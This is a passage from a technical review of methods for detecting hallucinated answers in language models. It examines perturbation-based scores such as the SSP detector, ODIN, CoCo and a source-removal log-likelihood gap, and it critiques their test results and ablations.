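|---|---|---|---|
| Widely repeated misconception | no | large | supported |
| Fact known by heart, with a redundant passage | yes | small | unsupported |
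| False answer copied from a false passage | no | large | supported |
| Lucky guess | yes | small | unsupported |

If a test set contained only these cases, every false answer would rank above every true one and the AUROC would be 0. The method's performance therefore depends partly on how common these cases are.

Misconceptions are common in TruthfulQA, which includes the question "Why do veins appear blue?" A model may have read many times that the blood in veins is blue, and learned this the same way it learned true facts. The word "veins" can then prompt the false answer just as reliably as it would a true one, so obscuring the word should make either answer less likely to a similar degree. Tong and colleagues attribute 48% of the errors on TriviaQA to wrong knowledge of this general kind, and recommend checking such answers against an outside source. The gradient method may have trouble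 here too. Liew and colleagues expect errors to be fragile because the model memorised them from sparse or noisy patterns, but a popular misconception appears in many contexts, as a fact does.

When a passage is redundant, a model can have evidence for its answer without depending on it. Luo and colleagues' experiments include a question about who was the last emperor of the Han dynasty, with a passage naming Emperor Xian. If the model already learned this in training, obscuring the passage might lower the answer's probability only from 0.97 to 0.95 (invented figures). The small drop would make the answer look unsupported, even though both the passage and the model's training support it. Perturbing the question along with the passage could reveal the support from training.

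The passage that puts the Java Trench in the Pacific gives real support to a false answer. Obscuring the passage should greatly lower the probability of "Pacific Ocean". This large drop is the correct result for a support score, but Luo and colleagues label answers by truth, so it would count as a mistake in their test.

Lucky guesses are more common than the name suggests, because models are rewarded for guessing, as Kalai and colleagues describe. If a model guesses on 40% of a set of two-option questions, about 20% of all its answers will be lucky guesses. These have no more support than the unlucky ones, so even a score that measured support perfectly would do no better than chance at ranking right guesses above wrong ones. A cautious reader might want both flagged, but a test that labels answers by truth will penalise the score for flagging the lucky ones.

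### The precedent in image classification

The idea that familiar inputs are more sensitive to small changes has a precedent in image classification. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) presents ODIN, a method for detecting images unlike those a classifier was trained on. A classifier trained on only ten kinds of object must still assign one of them to a photograph of something else, and it often does so with high confidence. Yixuan Li co-wrote both this paper and the one on noise prompts, but the later paper credits attacks on text models, not ODIN, as the inspiration for its perturbation.

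ODIN takes the probability $S$ of the classifier's top class and makes a tiny change to every number in the image $x$, in whichever direction raises that probability:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \log S(x))$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \log S$ shows how fast the log-probability responds to each number in the image, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the change. For small changes,

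$$\log S(\tilde{x}) \approx \log S(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \log S(x)\|_1$$

where the last term adds up the absolute values of the gradient. Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tend to have larger gradients, even when they start from the same score as unfamiliar ones. The perturbation therefore raises their scores more and widens the gap. ODIN also divides the classifier's raw scores by a large constant before converting them into probabilities, a step known as temperature scaling.

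In one test, with the cut-off set so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images it wrongly accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. Temperature scaling and input perturbation both contributed, but according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), temperature scaling can improve the separation between familiar and unfamiliar images more than perturbation does.

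The precedent supports part of the argument. The images started with equal scores, so a ceiling effect can't explain why the familiar ones reacted more. A reaction to perturbation can therefore carry information that the starting probability lacks. To a first approximation, reversing the change would lower each score by as much as the original change raised it, so familiar images would fall further. This matches the order that Luo and colleagues predict.

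However, ODIN uses the gradient to choose the most effective direction for each image. The effects of random changes of the same size would partly cancel and average roughly zero. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 numbers, and if the score were equally sensitive to all of them, a random change would typically have about 1/55 of the effect of ODIN's change ($\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$). A stylistic sentence written without reference to the gradient is closer to a random change, while Luo and colleagues' trained noise is closer to ODIN's.

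Familiarity is also a poor measure of truth. A cat photo that the classifier mistakes for a dog still counts as familiar, and so would a popular misconception. Liang and colleagues also tried a harder task, in which they trained on 80 of the 100 classes in one image collection and treated the remaining 20 as unfamiliar. ODIN raised the AUROC only from 0.766 to 0.778 on one network. Telling right from wrong answers to similar trivia questions is probably closer to this task than to the easier one, where the familiar and unfamiliar images came from different collections. Moreover, in their score for language models, Liew and colleagues treated a large gradient as a sign of error, though they took the gradient with respect to the model's weights, not its input.

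ODIN also needed examples of the unfamiliar images it was meant to detect. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that the original method chose the size of the change from 21 values, using a set of half familiar and half unfamiliar images, and repeated the search for each new source of unfamiliar images. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant, but that too large a change made detection worse. Even with images, then, the greater sensitivity of familiar inputs helped detection only when the noise had the right size and direction.

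## A trained version of the idea and its test results

Luo and colleagues trained a detector, Sample-Specific Prompting (SSP), that learns from labelled answers how to disturb each input and how to measure the language model's reaction. In their tests, it ranked answers better on average than twelve other methods. But a trained detector can succeed for reasons other than the idea behind it, so we need to check which parts of SSP produce the result.

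### How the detector works

SSP starts with a question and the model's answer to it. It then takes five steps:

1. The model writes a noise prompt, a short stylistic sentence to follow the answer.
2. A two-layer network takes the embeddings of the question, the answer and the True/False question, and computes an adjustment. SSP adds this to the embeddings of the noise prompt.
3. The model processes the input twice, first with the True/False question directly after the answer, then with the adjusted noise between them.
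4. SSP takes the middle-layer representation from each pass. A three-layer network, the encoder, converts each one into a new vector.
5. The score is the cosine distance between the two vectors. A larger distance counts as a sign that the answer is true.

Training changes only the two small networks and leaves the language model as it is. It uses 100 questions with answers that already have a true or false label. If $c$ is the cosine similarity between the two vectors (1 minus the distance), the loss for one answer is

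$$\ell = \begin{cases} \max(0,\; c - 0.3) & \text{if the answer is true} \\ \max(0,\; 0.7 - c) & \text{if it is hallucinated} \end{cases}$$

Training makes 40 passes through the data to reduce the average loss. A true answer adds nothing to the loss once its similarity falls to 0.3, and a hallucinated answer adds nothing as long as its similarity stays above 0.7. If the noise barely changes either kind of answer at first, and both have a similarity of 0.8, the hallucinated answer has a loss of 0 and the true one has a loss of 0.5. Training therefore pushes the true answer's two vectors apart.

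The loss therefore imposes the order that the sensitivity reading predicts, so finding this order in the training answers would show nothing about how models naturally react to noise. Its presence in new answers shows that the networks learned something that generalises, though this may not be sensitivity.

### Results on four question sets

Luo and colleagues tested SSP on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Besides TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, they used CoQA, which contains conversations about passages, and TydiQA-GP, which contains single questions about passages.

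Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rated how closely each answer matched the reference answers in meaning, from 0 to 1, and answers rated above 0.5 counted as true. For the two sets with passages, DeepSeek-V3 received the reference answers and the model's answer but not the question, so it could easily misjudge a correct answer that was worded differently. For example, one CoQA story has a bottle floating above some fish. If the reference answer is "a bottle" and the model answers "the thing floating overhead", a judge can't tell from those two phrases alone that they match.

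The twelve baselines include self-evaluation and several methods that sample ten more answers and check whether they agree. One of these, SelfCheckGPT, uses a separate model to check whether the new answers support or contradict the original. Other baselines, including EarlyDetec, use the model's internal states. The most important of these for this comparison is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled answers to predict from the unperturbed representation whether an answer is true.

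The table gives AUROC as a percentage, as Luo and colleagues do, so 50 is guessing.

| Model | Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TydiQA-GP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SSP | 73.43 | 79.07 | 75.02 | 73.98 | 75.38 |
| Llama | Linear probe | 68.65 | 75.48 | 70.58 | 71.92 | 71.66 |
| Llama | Self-evaluation | 53.18 | 77.06 | 62.30 | 76.69 | 67.31 |
| Llama | SelfCheckGPT | 58.74 | 77.56 | 78.67 | 51.29 | 66.57 |
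| Qwen | SSP | 72.03 | 74.01 | 72.43 | 72.40 | 72.72 |
| Qwen | EarlyDetec | 66.99 | 73.13 | 67.24 | 69.16 | 69.13 |
| Qwen | Linear probe | 70.58 | 63.15 | 68.46 | 69.72 | 67.98 |
| Qwen | SelfCheckGPT | 65.88 | 72.36 | 74.18 | 56.50 | 67.23 |

SSP has the best average on both models, 3.72 points ahead of the linear probe on Llama and 3.59 ahead of EarlyDetec on Qwen. It is also the most consistent method. Its lowest score in the eight tests is 72.03, while every baseline drops below 67 at least once.

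At least one baseline outperforms SSP in three of the eight tests. SelfCheckGPT scores higher on CoQA with both models, and a simpler measure of word overlap between sampled answers also scores higher with Llama (77.47). On TydiQA-GP with Llama, self-evaluation, which uses no noise or labelled answers, outperforms SSP by 2.71 points. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method for finding a true/false direction in the internal states without labels, also scores slightly higher than SSP there (74.11). This contradicts Luo and colleagues' statement that SSP consistently outperforms the internal-state methods across data sets.

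Self-evaluation might have done better still with a different formula. Luo and colleagues scored it by the log-probability of option "A" alone, without dividing by the combined probability of "A" and "B". If a model puts much of its probability on other tokens for some questions, those questions get lower scores whether the model favors "A" or "B".

Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with labels from two other measures of similarity to the reference answer. ROUGE-L counts shared words in order, and BLEURT is a trained similarity model.

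| Labels from | SSP on Llama | Best baseline | SSP on Qwen | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.38 | 71.66 | 72.72 | 69.13 |
| ROUGE-L | 74.94 | 73.17 | 72.48 | 71.49 |
| BLEURT | 74.30 | 73.38 | 72.17 | 70.96 |

SSP still has the best average every time, but its lead falls to between 0.92 and 1.77 points. Its own scores hardly change, so the lead shrinks mainly because the baselines score higher. For example, HaloScope, another internal-state method, scores 63.00 on TriviaQA with Qwen under DeepSeek's labels and 75.71 under ROUGE-L. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also reports that detectors' scores can change considerably depending on whether the labels come from ROUGE or a language model.

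Luo and colleagues give no spread for their results, so it is hard to know whether SSP's leads of one to four points would hold if the experiment were repeated. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) reports spreads of 0.94 to 6.75 points in eight tests of TSV, a comparable detector that also uses internal states. If SSP varies as much, some of its leads on individual question sets could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain why it came first on average under three kinds of label and with two models.

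### Which parts of the detector matter

Luo and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of SSP and measured the effect on Llama.

| Version | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TydiQA-GP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SSP | 73.43 | 79.07 | 75.02 | 73.98 | 75.38 |
| No model-written sentence | 72.20 | 79.95 | 74.21 | 73.44 | 74.95 |
| One learned noise prompt for all answers | 70.21 | 76.21 | 66.88 | 73.05 | 71.59 |
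| One fixed sentence for all answers | 68.81 | 75.49 | 66.75 | 72.67 | 70.93 |
| No encoder | 65.87 | 67.03 | 57.90 | 72.47 | 65.82 |

Removing the encoder lowers the average the most, by 9.56 points, to below self-evaluation (67.31). This version comes closest in these experiments to measuring the model's own reaction, because it compares the middle-layer representations without another network in between. It scores 12.69 points higher than self-evaluation on TruthfulQA, but 4 to 10 points lower on the other three sets.

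All four of its scores are still above 50, so the representations of true answers did tend to shift more, which gives some support to the sensitivity reading. However, Luo and colleagues trained the noise on labelled answers to produce this difference, so the result doesn't show that ordinary noise would do the same.

Another difficulty is that the encoder can produce a good score even when the noise changes the representations of true and hallucinated answers equally. Suppose the representation contains a number $t$, which is 1 for true answers and 0 for hallucinated ones, and a number $n$, which the noise raises from 0 to 1 for every answer. The encoder can compute $g = \max(0,\; t + n - 1)$ and output the vector $(1 - g,\; g)$.

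| Answer | Vector without noise | Vector with noise | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ($t = 1$) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Hallucinated ($t = 0$) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |

The score separates the two kinds of answer perfectly, although the noise changed both representations by the same amount. All the useful information was in $t$, so a classifier could have used $t$ without any noise. Real representations don't contain such a clean number, but the linear probe's average of 71.66 shows that they contain a good deal of information about truth before any perturbation.

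The obvious control is a three-layer classifier trained on the unperturbed representation with the same 100 labels. If it matched SSP, the noise would be unnecessary. Luo and colleagues report only the linear probe, which is simpler than their encoder, so part of SSP's lead might come from its more flexible network.

The versions with simpler noise make this more plausible. The average is 70.93 with one fixed sentence for all answers and 71.59 with one learned noise prompt. Both are slightly below the linear probe, a simple classifier that uses no perturbation, so these perturbations gave no advantage over it.

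SSP comes out ahead only when the noise is tailored to each answer. Tailoring adds 3.79 points to the average score of the single learned prompt, and more than half of the total gain comes from CoQA. But tailoring can also help when true answers are no more sensitive to noise than false ones. The network that adjusts the noise receives the question and the answer, and the loss is lower when true answers shift further, so the network could learn to produce stronger noise for answers worded like the true answers in the training set. Those answers would then shift further even if they were no more sensitive. Giving every answer noise of the same strength would rule this out.

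The sentence that the model writes makes almost no difference to the scores. Without it, the average falls by 0.43 points and the TriviaQA score rises by 0.88. The results are therefore weak evidence of how models react to a stylistic remark, the perturbation that SSP's instruction describes. Leaving the sentence out would also reduce the computation SSP needs, since the model would write nothing before the two passes.

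### The reversed-direction experiment

If true answers are naturally more sensitive to noise, training a detector to expect the opposite should work badly. Luo and colleagues tried to test this by swapping the two thresholds in the loss, using 0.7 for true answers and 0.3 for hallucinated ones. The average AUROC on Llama fell from 75.38 to 67.57. About half of the total drop came from TruthfulQA, which fell from 73.43 to 58.02, while TydiQA-GP fell only from 73.98 to 71.38. Luo and colleagues take the drop as confirmation that the original direction is right.

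Swapping the thresholds in the published loss does not reverse its direction, though. It gives

$$\ell = \begin{cases} \max(0,\; c - 0.7) & \text{if the answer is true} \\ \max(0,\; 0.3 - c) & \text{if it is hallucinated} \end{cases}$$

This still penalises true answers for being too similar and hallucinated answers for being too different, but it is much more lenient because any answer with a similarity between 0.3 and 0.7 has no loss. Reversing these penalties would mean using $\max(0,\; 0.7 - c)$ for true answers and $\max(0,\; c - 0.3)$ for hallucinated ones.

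The results of another experiment fit this explanation. Luo and colleagues tried five pairs of thresholds on TriviaQA, and the "reversed" setting continues that series.

| Threshold for true answers | Threshold for hallucinated answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 78.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 78.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 79.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 77.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 74.58 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 ("reversed") | 70.93 |

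Performance is steady while the thresholds are far apart and declines as the loss becomes more lenient. The last row appears to continue that decline, so it doesn't need to be explained by a natural difference between true and hallucinated answers.

The code may have reversed the loss properly, and the description may be wrong. The meaning of 67.57 would then depend on the scoring rule. If larger distances still counted as a sign of truth, training would have failed to reverse the natural order, which would be strong evidence for the sensitivity reading. If Luo and colleagues also reversed the scoring rule, the detector would have learned the opposite order fairly well, and its score would probably be due mostly to the labels.

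In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, Luan, Li and colleagues (2026) train small networks as a detector on the opposite assumption, that a model is stable under perturbation where it has the facts and unstable where it tends to hallucinate. They also report consistent improvements over existing methods. The two detectors measure different things, so both results could be correct. But since both approaches have had reported success, it is risky to infer from a trained detector's AUROC which kind of answer is naturally more sensitive.

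### More labels and unfamiliar questions

SSP's advantage over the linear probe is clearest when labels are scarce. On TruthfulQA with Llama, Luo and colleagues increased the number of labelled answers from 100 to 512 and kept the test set the same.

| Labelled answers | SSP | Linear probe | SSP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73.43 | 68.65 | 4.78 |
| 200 | 73.28 | 72.13 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 72.13 | 73.44 | −1.31 |
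| 400 | 74.94 | 74.21 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 75.29 | 74.07 | 1.22 |
| 512 | 77.18 | 76.74 | 0.44 |

The lead drops sharply between 100 and 200 labels and is small or negative from then on. The probe gains 2.67 points between 500 and 512 labels, more than 12 extra labels would normally explain, which gives a rough idea of how noisy these figures are.

The small test set is another reason for caution. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so training on 512 leaves at most 305 for testing. With 305 answers, half of them true, an AUROC near 73 has a standard error of about 3 points. Comparing two detectors on the same answers is somewhat more precise, but a lead of 0.44 points is indistinguishable from zero.

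If SSP's noise helps most when labels are scarce, the advantage could matter in practice, because labelling is expensive. But it would be weaker evidence for the theory. If perturbation revealed something about truth that is missing from the unperturbed representation, SSP should stay clearly ahead however many labels the probe receives.

Luo and colleagues also trained SSP on one question set and tested it on another, again with Llama. Each row gives the set used for training.

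| Trained on | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TydiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 73.43 | 59.51 | 61.24 | 67.57 |
| TriviaQA | 60.21 | 79.07 | 54.83 | 73.89 |
| CoQA | 61.56 | 55.70 | 75.02 | 67.82 |
| TydiQA-GP | 60.93 | 63.01 | 57.32 | 73.98 |

The paper emphasises the transfer from TriviaQA to TydiQA-GP, where SSP scores almost as well as it does after training on TydiQA-GP itself. That is by far the best of the twelve transfers. The average across all twelve is 62.0, about 13 points below the average for training and testing on the same dataset.

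The linear probe averages 60.5 across the same twelve transfers. SSP does better in nine of them, but its average lead is only 1.5 points. All twelve of SSP's scores are above chance, so it learns something that carries over, though apparently not much more than the probe.

Self-evaluation would have been a better choice than SSP on three of the four sets for someone without labelled answers from the set being tested. It averages 67.31 without training. On TriviaQA it scores 77.06, while SSP trained on another set scores between 55.70 and 63.01. The exception is TruthfulQA, where self-evaluation scores only 53.18 and every version of SSP trained on another set scores above 60.

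SSP scores only about 60 when it is trained on TruthfulQA and tested on TriviaQA, or the reverse. Neither set includes passages, so a general tendency for true answers to react more strongly should carry over between them. The low scores suggest that SSP relies partly on features specific to each set, such as the form of the answers. The tendency might also be real but require different noise in each set, in which case a user would need labelled answers for every new kind of question.

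### The drop in probability remains untested

Luo and colleagues motivate SSP with the difference between the probability of "True" before and after the noise, but they report no AUROC for that difference. Their tables include self-evaluation, which uses only the probability before the noise, and SSP, a classifier that uses the output of a trained encoder instead of either probability. The results therefore don't show how well the difference alone performs.

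The missing test would have needed little extra computation, because SSP already runs the model with and without the noise. Those passes provide both probabilities, and subtracting them requires no encoder. Using a fixed or model-written sentence would also remove the need for labels. If the plain drop in probability clearly beat self-evaluation's averages of 67.31 on Llama and 54.48 on Qwen, the result would be direct evidence for the sensitivity reading. A similar score would be harder to interpret, because the drop partly reflects the starting probability.

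No one seems to have published a replication of SSP or a direct test of the plain drop. Luo and colleagues posted their paper on 3 June 2025, and in February 2026 it was still in its first version and listed no journal or conference. Tong and colleagues cited it as a preprint in September 2026. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* compares its method with twelve others, including several of the same baselines, but not with SSP.

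Luo and colleagues also say they were the first to use sensitivity to input perturbation to detect hallucinations. This claim needs some qualification, since *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within* had already proposed a perturbation-driven detector in November 2024.

The keyword experiment by Tong and colleagues is the closest thing to a test without training. The shift was slightly larger for correct answers than for wrong ones. Each reported figure is the absolute value of an average of signed effects, so shifts in opposite directions cancel. If half of the wrong answers shifted by +1 and half by −1, the figure would be 0, even though every answer had reacted strongly. The figures therefore show that the average shifts were similar, but not that individual answers were equally sensitive.

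Tong and colleagues argue that the direction of the shift is essential, because one phrase in a question can support the right answer while another supports the wrong one. SSP's cosine distance, like the absolute difference that inspired it, ignores direction.

They also ran a control that Luo and colleagues did not, comparing their detector on the scientist questions with an otherwise matched version without the perturbation features. The full detector ranked answers better, so perturbation can add information to a trained classifier. However, their features cover both rounds of keyword changes and are much richer than a single distance.

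## Removing passages or changing the subject of the question

Adding a sentence after an answer doesn't change the evidence for it, so any fall in the answer's probability is hard to interpret. Deleting the passage that supports an answer, or scrambling the name a question is about, changes the evidence itself. Several groups have measured how these changes affect an answer's probability without using a trained encoder, so their experiments test more directly than SSP whether sensitivity indicates confidence.

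### Masking the source of a summary

A model that summarises an article may write a phrase because the article contains it, or because the phrase is common in its training text. A model that has often met "green leaves", for example, may write those words about an article on red maple leaves. To separate the two influences, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, proposed a score called CoCo (short for counterfactual consistency). They pick out the key words $Y'$ of a finished summary, such as its nouns and verbs, and mask the parts of the article $X$ that are relevant to them, which gives a damaged article $X'$. A separate summarising model then scores the same summary against both versions, and CoCo is the average fall in probability:

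$$\text{CoCo} = \frac{1}{|Y'|}\sum_{y_t \in Y'}\left[p(y_t \mid X, y_{<t}) - p(y_t \mid X', y_{<t})\right]$$

In one example, the source article is about Tiger Woods practising at Augusta National on Monday, and the summary begins "The American". The probability of "Monday" fell by 0.63 and that of "Augusta" by 0.41, but that of "American" fell by only 0.03. Xie and colleagues count "American" as an error because his nationality is not in the article. Woods is American, so the small drop correctly indicates that the article doesn't support the word, but it would be misleading as a sign that the word is false.

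The table gives the correlations between CoCo scores and human ratings of how well summaries matched their articles. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Summaries | Relevant sentences masked | Whole article masked | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235 from CNN/Daily Mail | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 239 from XSUM | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1,200 from SummEval | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

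Masking the relevant sentences beat both masking the whole article and the best earlier score on every set. On SummEval, masking only five words around each key word did slightly better (0.44). The correlation of 0.24 on XSUM accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings.

A mask can remove too much or too little of the input. Xie and colleagues warn that a summarising model may give every word a probability near zero when its input is empty, because it was never trained on empty articles. Each word's drop would then equal its starting probability, the largest drop possible, and the perturbation would add no information. Masking single words removes too little, since the model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

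Later scores applied the same comparison to other kinds of text. PMI-Faith, a mutual-information score from Nandwani and colleagues, applies it to chatbot replies, and ConSens applies it to answers about a passage. Both give one number for a whole reply, which is little help in finding which sentence the model invented.

### Scoring each sentence with and without its sources

Bouke tested the log-likelihood gap on single sentences from answers produced by retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system supplies source text and a language model answers from it. The detector needs only two passes, one with all the source text and one with none, and flags sentences with a small gap as suspect. It needs labelled examples only to choose the cut-off. Bouke also split each source text into five chunks, removed them one at a time (leave-one-out scoring), and trained a simple classifier on six features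 from all these passes, together with perplexity and length.

The labels record whether the source text supports a sentence, not whether the sentence is true. Three collections supplied them:

- RAGTruth has summaries, descriptions of data and answers to questions, in which people marked the unsupported stretches. Bouke sampled 600 responses with 4,191 sentences, 534 of them unsupported.
- TofuEval has 884 summaries of 50 meetings.
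- RAGBench has 598 short answers to questions, mostly from a biomedical set called PubMedQA.

Answers about the same document share wording, so a classifier trained on some of them could recognise the rest. Bouke avoided this by putting all the data about each document in either the development set or the test set.

On RAGTruth, six models from four families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, each scored answers that none of them had written. The two-pass gap had AUROCs of 0.717 to 0.745, meaning that a supported sentence had a larger gap than an unsupported one nearly three times out of four. Perplexity, which uses the answer's probability with the sources and no perturbation, had AUROCs of only 0.597 to 0.666.

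The work on SSP lacks this comparison. The fall in log-probability ranks sentences better than the starting probability does, and it involves no encoder that could have learned to recognise supported sentences by other means. This is fair but moderate evidence for the sensitivity reading when the labels record whether a sentence is supported.

Bouke also ran several competing detectors on the same sentences. MiniCheck is a fact-checking model trained on labelled examples. The judge, a language model with 14 billion parameters, estimates the probability that the source supports each sentence. ContextCite, another perturbation method, removes random combinations of sources and estimates how much each source contributed. The table gives AUROCs with the largest scorer, using the best version of each competitor.

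| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pass gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Trained classifier on all features | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The judge performed best in every comparison. Adding the sensitivity features to its verdicts lowered the AUROC from 0.853 to 0.844 on RAGTruth and from 0.881 to 0.851 on TofuEval, but the features raised the AUROC of weaker fact-checkers on RAGTruth by 0.03 to 0.07. A detector that reads the source and the claim together seems to capture most of what the perturbation reveals.

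The main reason to use the gap is therefore that it takes less computation. With the smallest scorer, it needs about 429 billion arithmetic operations per sentence, about 47 times fewer than the judge's 20,376 billion, but its AUROC is then 0.717 rather than 0.745 or 0.773. MiniCheck needs 717 billion operations and reaches 0.831, so anyone who can use a trained fact-checker gets a much better ranking for a little more computation. The trained classifier with the 14-billion-parameter scorer is hard to recommend on these figures, because it takes about 25 times as much computation as MiniCheck and ranks the sentences less well.

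### Why the sentence matters

Averaging the gap over a whole answer hides a single invented sentence. Suppose an answer has ten equally long sentences, nine with a gap of 0.80 and one with a gap of 0.05. The whole answer then has a gap of 0.725, which is still high. Bouke measured what is lost by averaging by giving every sentence the gap of its whole answer and comparing that with the sentence's own gap.

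| Collection | Sentence's own gap | Gap of the whole answer | Gain (paired estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.745 | 0.690 | 0.057 |
| TofuEval | 0.700 | 0.668 | 0.033 |
| RAGBench | 0.603 | 0.535 | 0.071 |

Sentence scores also help find answers that contain even one unsupported sentence. When Bouke ranked answers by their lowest sentence gap instead of their average gap, the AUROC rose by 0.077, to 0.814, on RAGTruth and by 0.089, to 0.697, on TofuEval. The gain was too small to distinguish from chance on RAGBench, and also on RAGTruth with smaller scorers.

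Bouke's comparison of single features suggests that it helps to keep the direction of a change. The signed gap scored 0.745, while the two features based on Jensen-Shannon divergence scored 0.65 and 0.61, no better than perplexity. The divergence counts any change in the next-token probabilities, and removing the sources changes these for invented sentences too. Supported sentences differ from invented ones in that their own words become less probable when the sources are removed.

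Leave-one-out scoring adds little to the ranking, since all six features together reach 0.763, but it also identifies the chunk whose removal lowers a sentence's score most. Three annotators checked that chunk for 120 supported sentences and found that it fully supported 58% of them and at least partly supported 82.5%. In a separate check on 556 sentences, a language model rated the chosen chunk at least partly supportive for 88.1%, compared with 16.4% for a random chunk. Both checks covered only supported sentences, and a reader could still mistake a chunk shown beside an invented sentence for evidence.

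### Priming, duplicates and answers known by heart

An unsupported sentence can have a large gap between its probability with and without the source, because the source makes words on the same topic more probable. Suppose a council discussed road repairs and postponed the vote, but the summary includes the sentence "The council approved the road repairs". Removing the meeting transcript makes "council", "road" and "repairs" much less probable. Only "approved" is wrong, and its small gap has little effect on the sentence's average. Scoring each word separately might expose the error, but function words and predictable endings would add noise.

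Leave-one-out scoring makes the opposite mistake when evidence is duplicated. Removing one copy leaves another in place, so a supported sentence shows hardly any drop and looks unsupported. Evidence split across chunks can have a similar effect. Bouke lists this as a failure of the detector, but the two-pass gap largely avoids the problem because that method removes every copy at once.

A third weakness appears on RAGBench, where the two-pass gap scores only 0.603. Bouke attributes this to the model's parametric knowledge, which often lets it answer a short factual question without the source, so the answer stays probable when the source is removed. This explanation is plausible and fits the ceiling on the log-likelihood gap. The question format isn't the cause, because the trained classifier scored 0.800 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. But RAGBench also had the longest sources,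 and the input limit cut text from 23.4% of its cases, so some gaps may be small because the supporting text was cut. Measuring how probable the supported sentences were without any source would help to separate these explanations.

### How far a passage narrows the answers

Instead of following one fixed answer, Yuan, Zhang and Kao (2025), in *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models*, measured how much a passage reduces the variety of a model's answers. Their method samples ten answers with the passage and ten without it. It groups answers that mean the same thing, counting two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, and computes the entropy of each set of groups:

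$$H = -\sum_k P(k)\log P(k), \qquad \Delta H = H_{\text{without passage}} - H_{\text{with passage}}$$

Here $P(k)$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If all ten answers agree when the model has the passage, the entropy is 0. If the ten answers without the passage fall into five groups of two, the entropy is $\log 5$, or about 1.61, so the passage reduces the entropy by 1.61. A large reduction counts as a sign that the passage determined the answer.

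A near-zero reduction in entropy is ambiguous, because the model may not need the passage or may fail to use it. Asked which coastline Southern California touches, a model answers "Pacific" with or without a passage, so entropy is low in both cases and the answer is right. When a model was asked about a major Norman export and given a passage about "fighting horsemen", it failed to use the passage and answered "armor", "horses" and "knights", so entropy was high both with and without it.

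To tell these cases apart, Yuan and colleagues also measure how similar all twenty answers are. Similarity is high if every answer is "Pacific" and low if the answers are scattered. The two measures can conflict. When a passage replaces scattered guesses with one correct answer, the entropy reduction is large but the twenty answers are dissimilar. They therefore use a small trained network to combine the measures into one confidence score.

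They tested it on Llama-3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using only questions that the passages could answer in the three general reading sets. Another model checked the answers against a reference, and a question counted as correct if most of its answers were. The table gives AUROCs for the entropy reduction alone, the best of six existing measures of agreement among sampled answers, and the combined score.

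| Questions | Llama: reduction | Llama: agreement | Llama: combined | Qwen: reduction | Qwen: agreement | Qwen: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.892 | 0.754 | 0.763 | 0.785 |
| SQuAD | 0.891 | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.736 | 0.744 | 0.779 |
| QuAC | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.717 | 0.744 | 0.753 |
| BioASQ | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.936 | 0.756 | 0.677 | 0.794 |
| EduQG | 0.763 | 0.943 | 0.957 | 0.888 | 0.879 | 0.906 |

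The combined score ranks first in all ten tests, by margins of 0.0004 to 0.117. Without the similarity measure, the entropy reduction beats the best of the six agreement measures in only two tests. This comparison favors the agreement measures because the best one was chosen after seeing the results, but the pattern still suggests that sensitivity to the passage is more useful as an addition to agreement than as a replacement for it.

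The entropy reduction performed worst on EduQG with Llama, which fits the "Pacific" case. EduQG contains educational questions, and Yuan and colleagues point out that models can answer many of them without the text, such as one on the characteristics of financial accounting. Adding the similarity measure raised the AUROC with Llama from 0.763 to 0.957. With Qwen, it raised the AUROC on the same questions by only 0.018, so background knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

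The entropy reduction also measures some of the stability that counts in an answer's favor on the rival reading, because it can be large only if the answers given with the passage agree with one another. But a passage can make the answers agree on something wrong. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the passage describes a boy who lives in a train car at the railroad tracks. The sample answers were mostly variations on "at the railroad tracks" with the passage, but ranged from "Detroit" to "A red brick house" without it. The response was labeled wrong because most answers left out the train car. The combined score was only 0.197, and the entropy reduction alone would be unlikely to give a score that low.

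### Noise on the name of the subject

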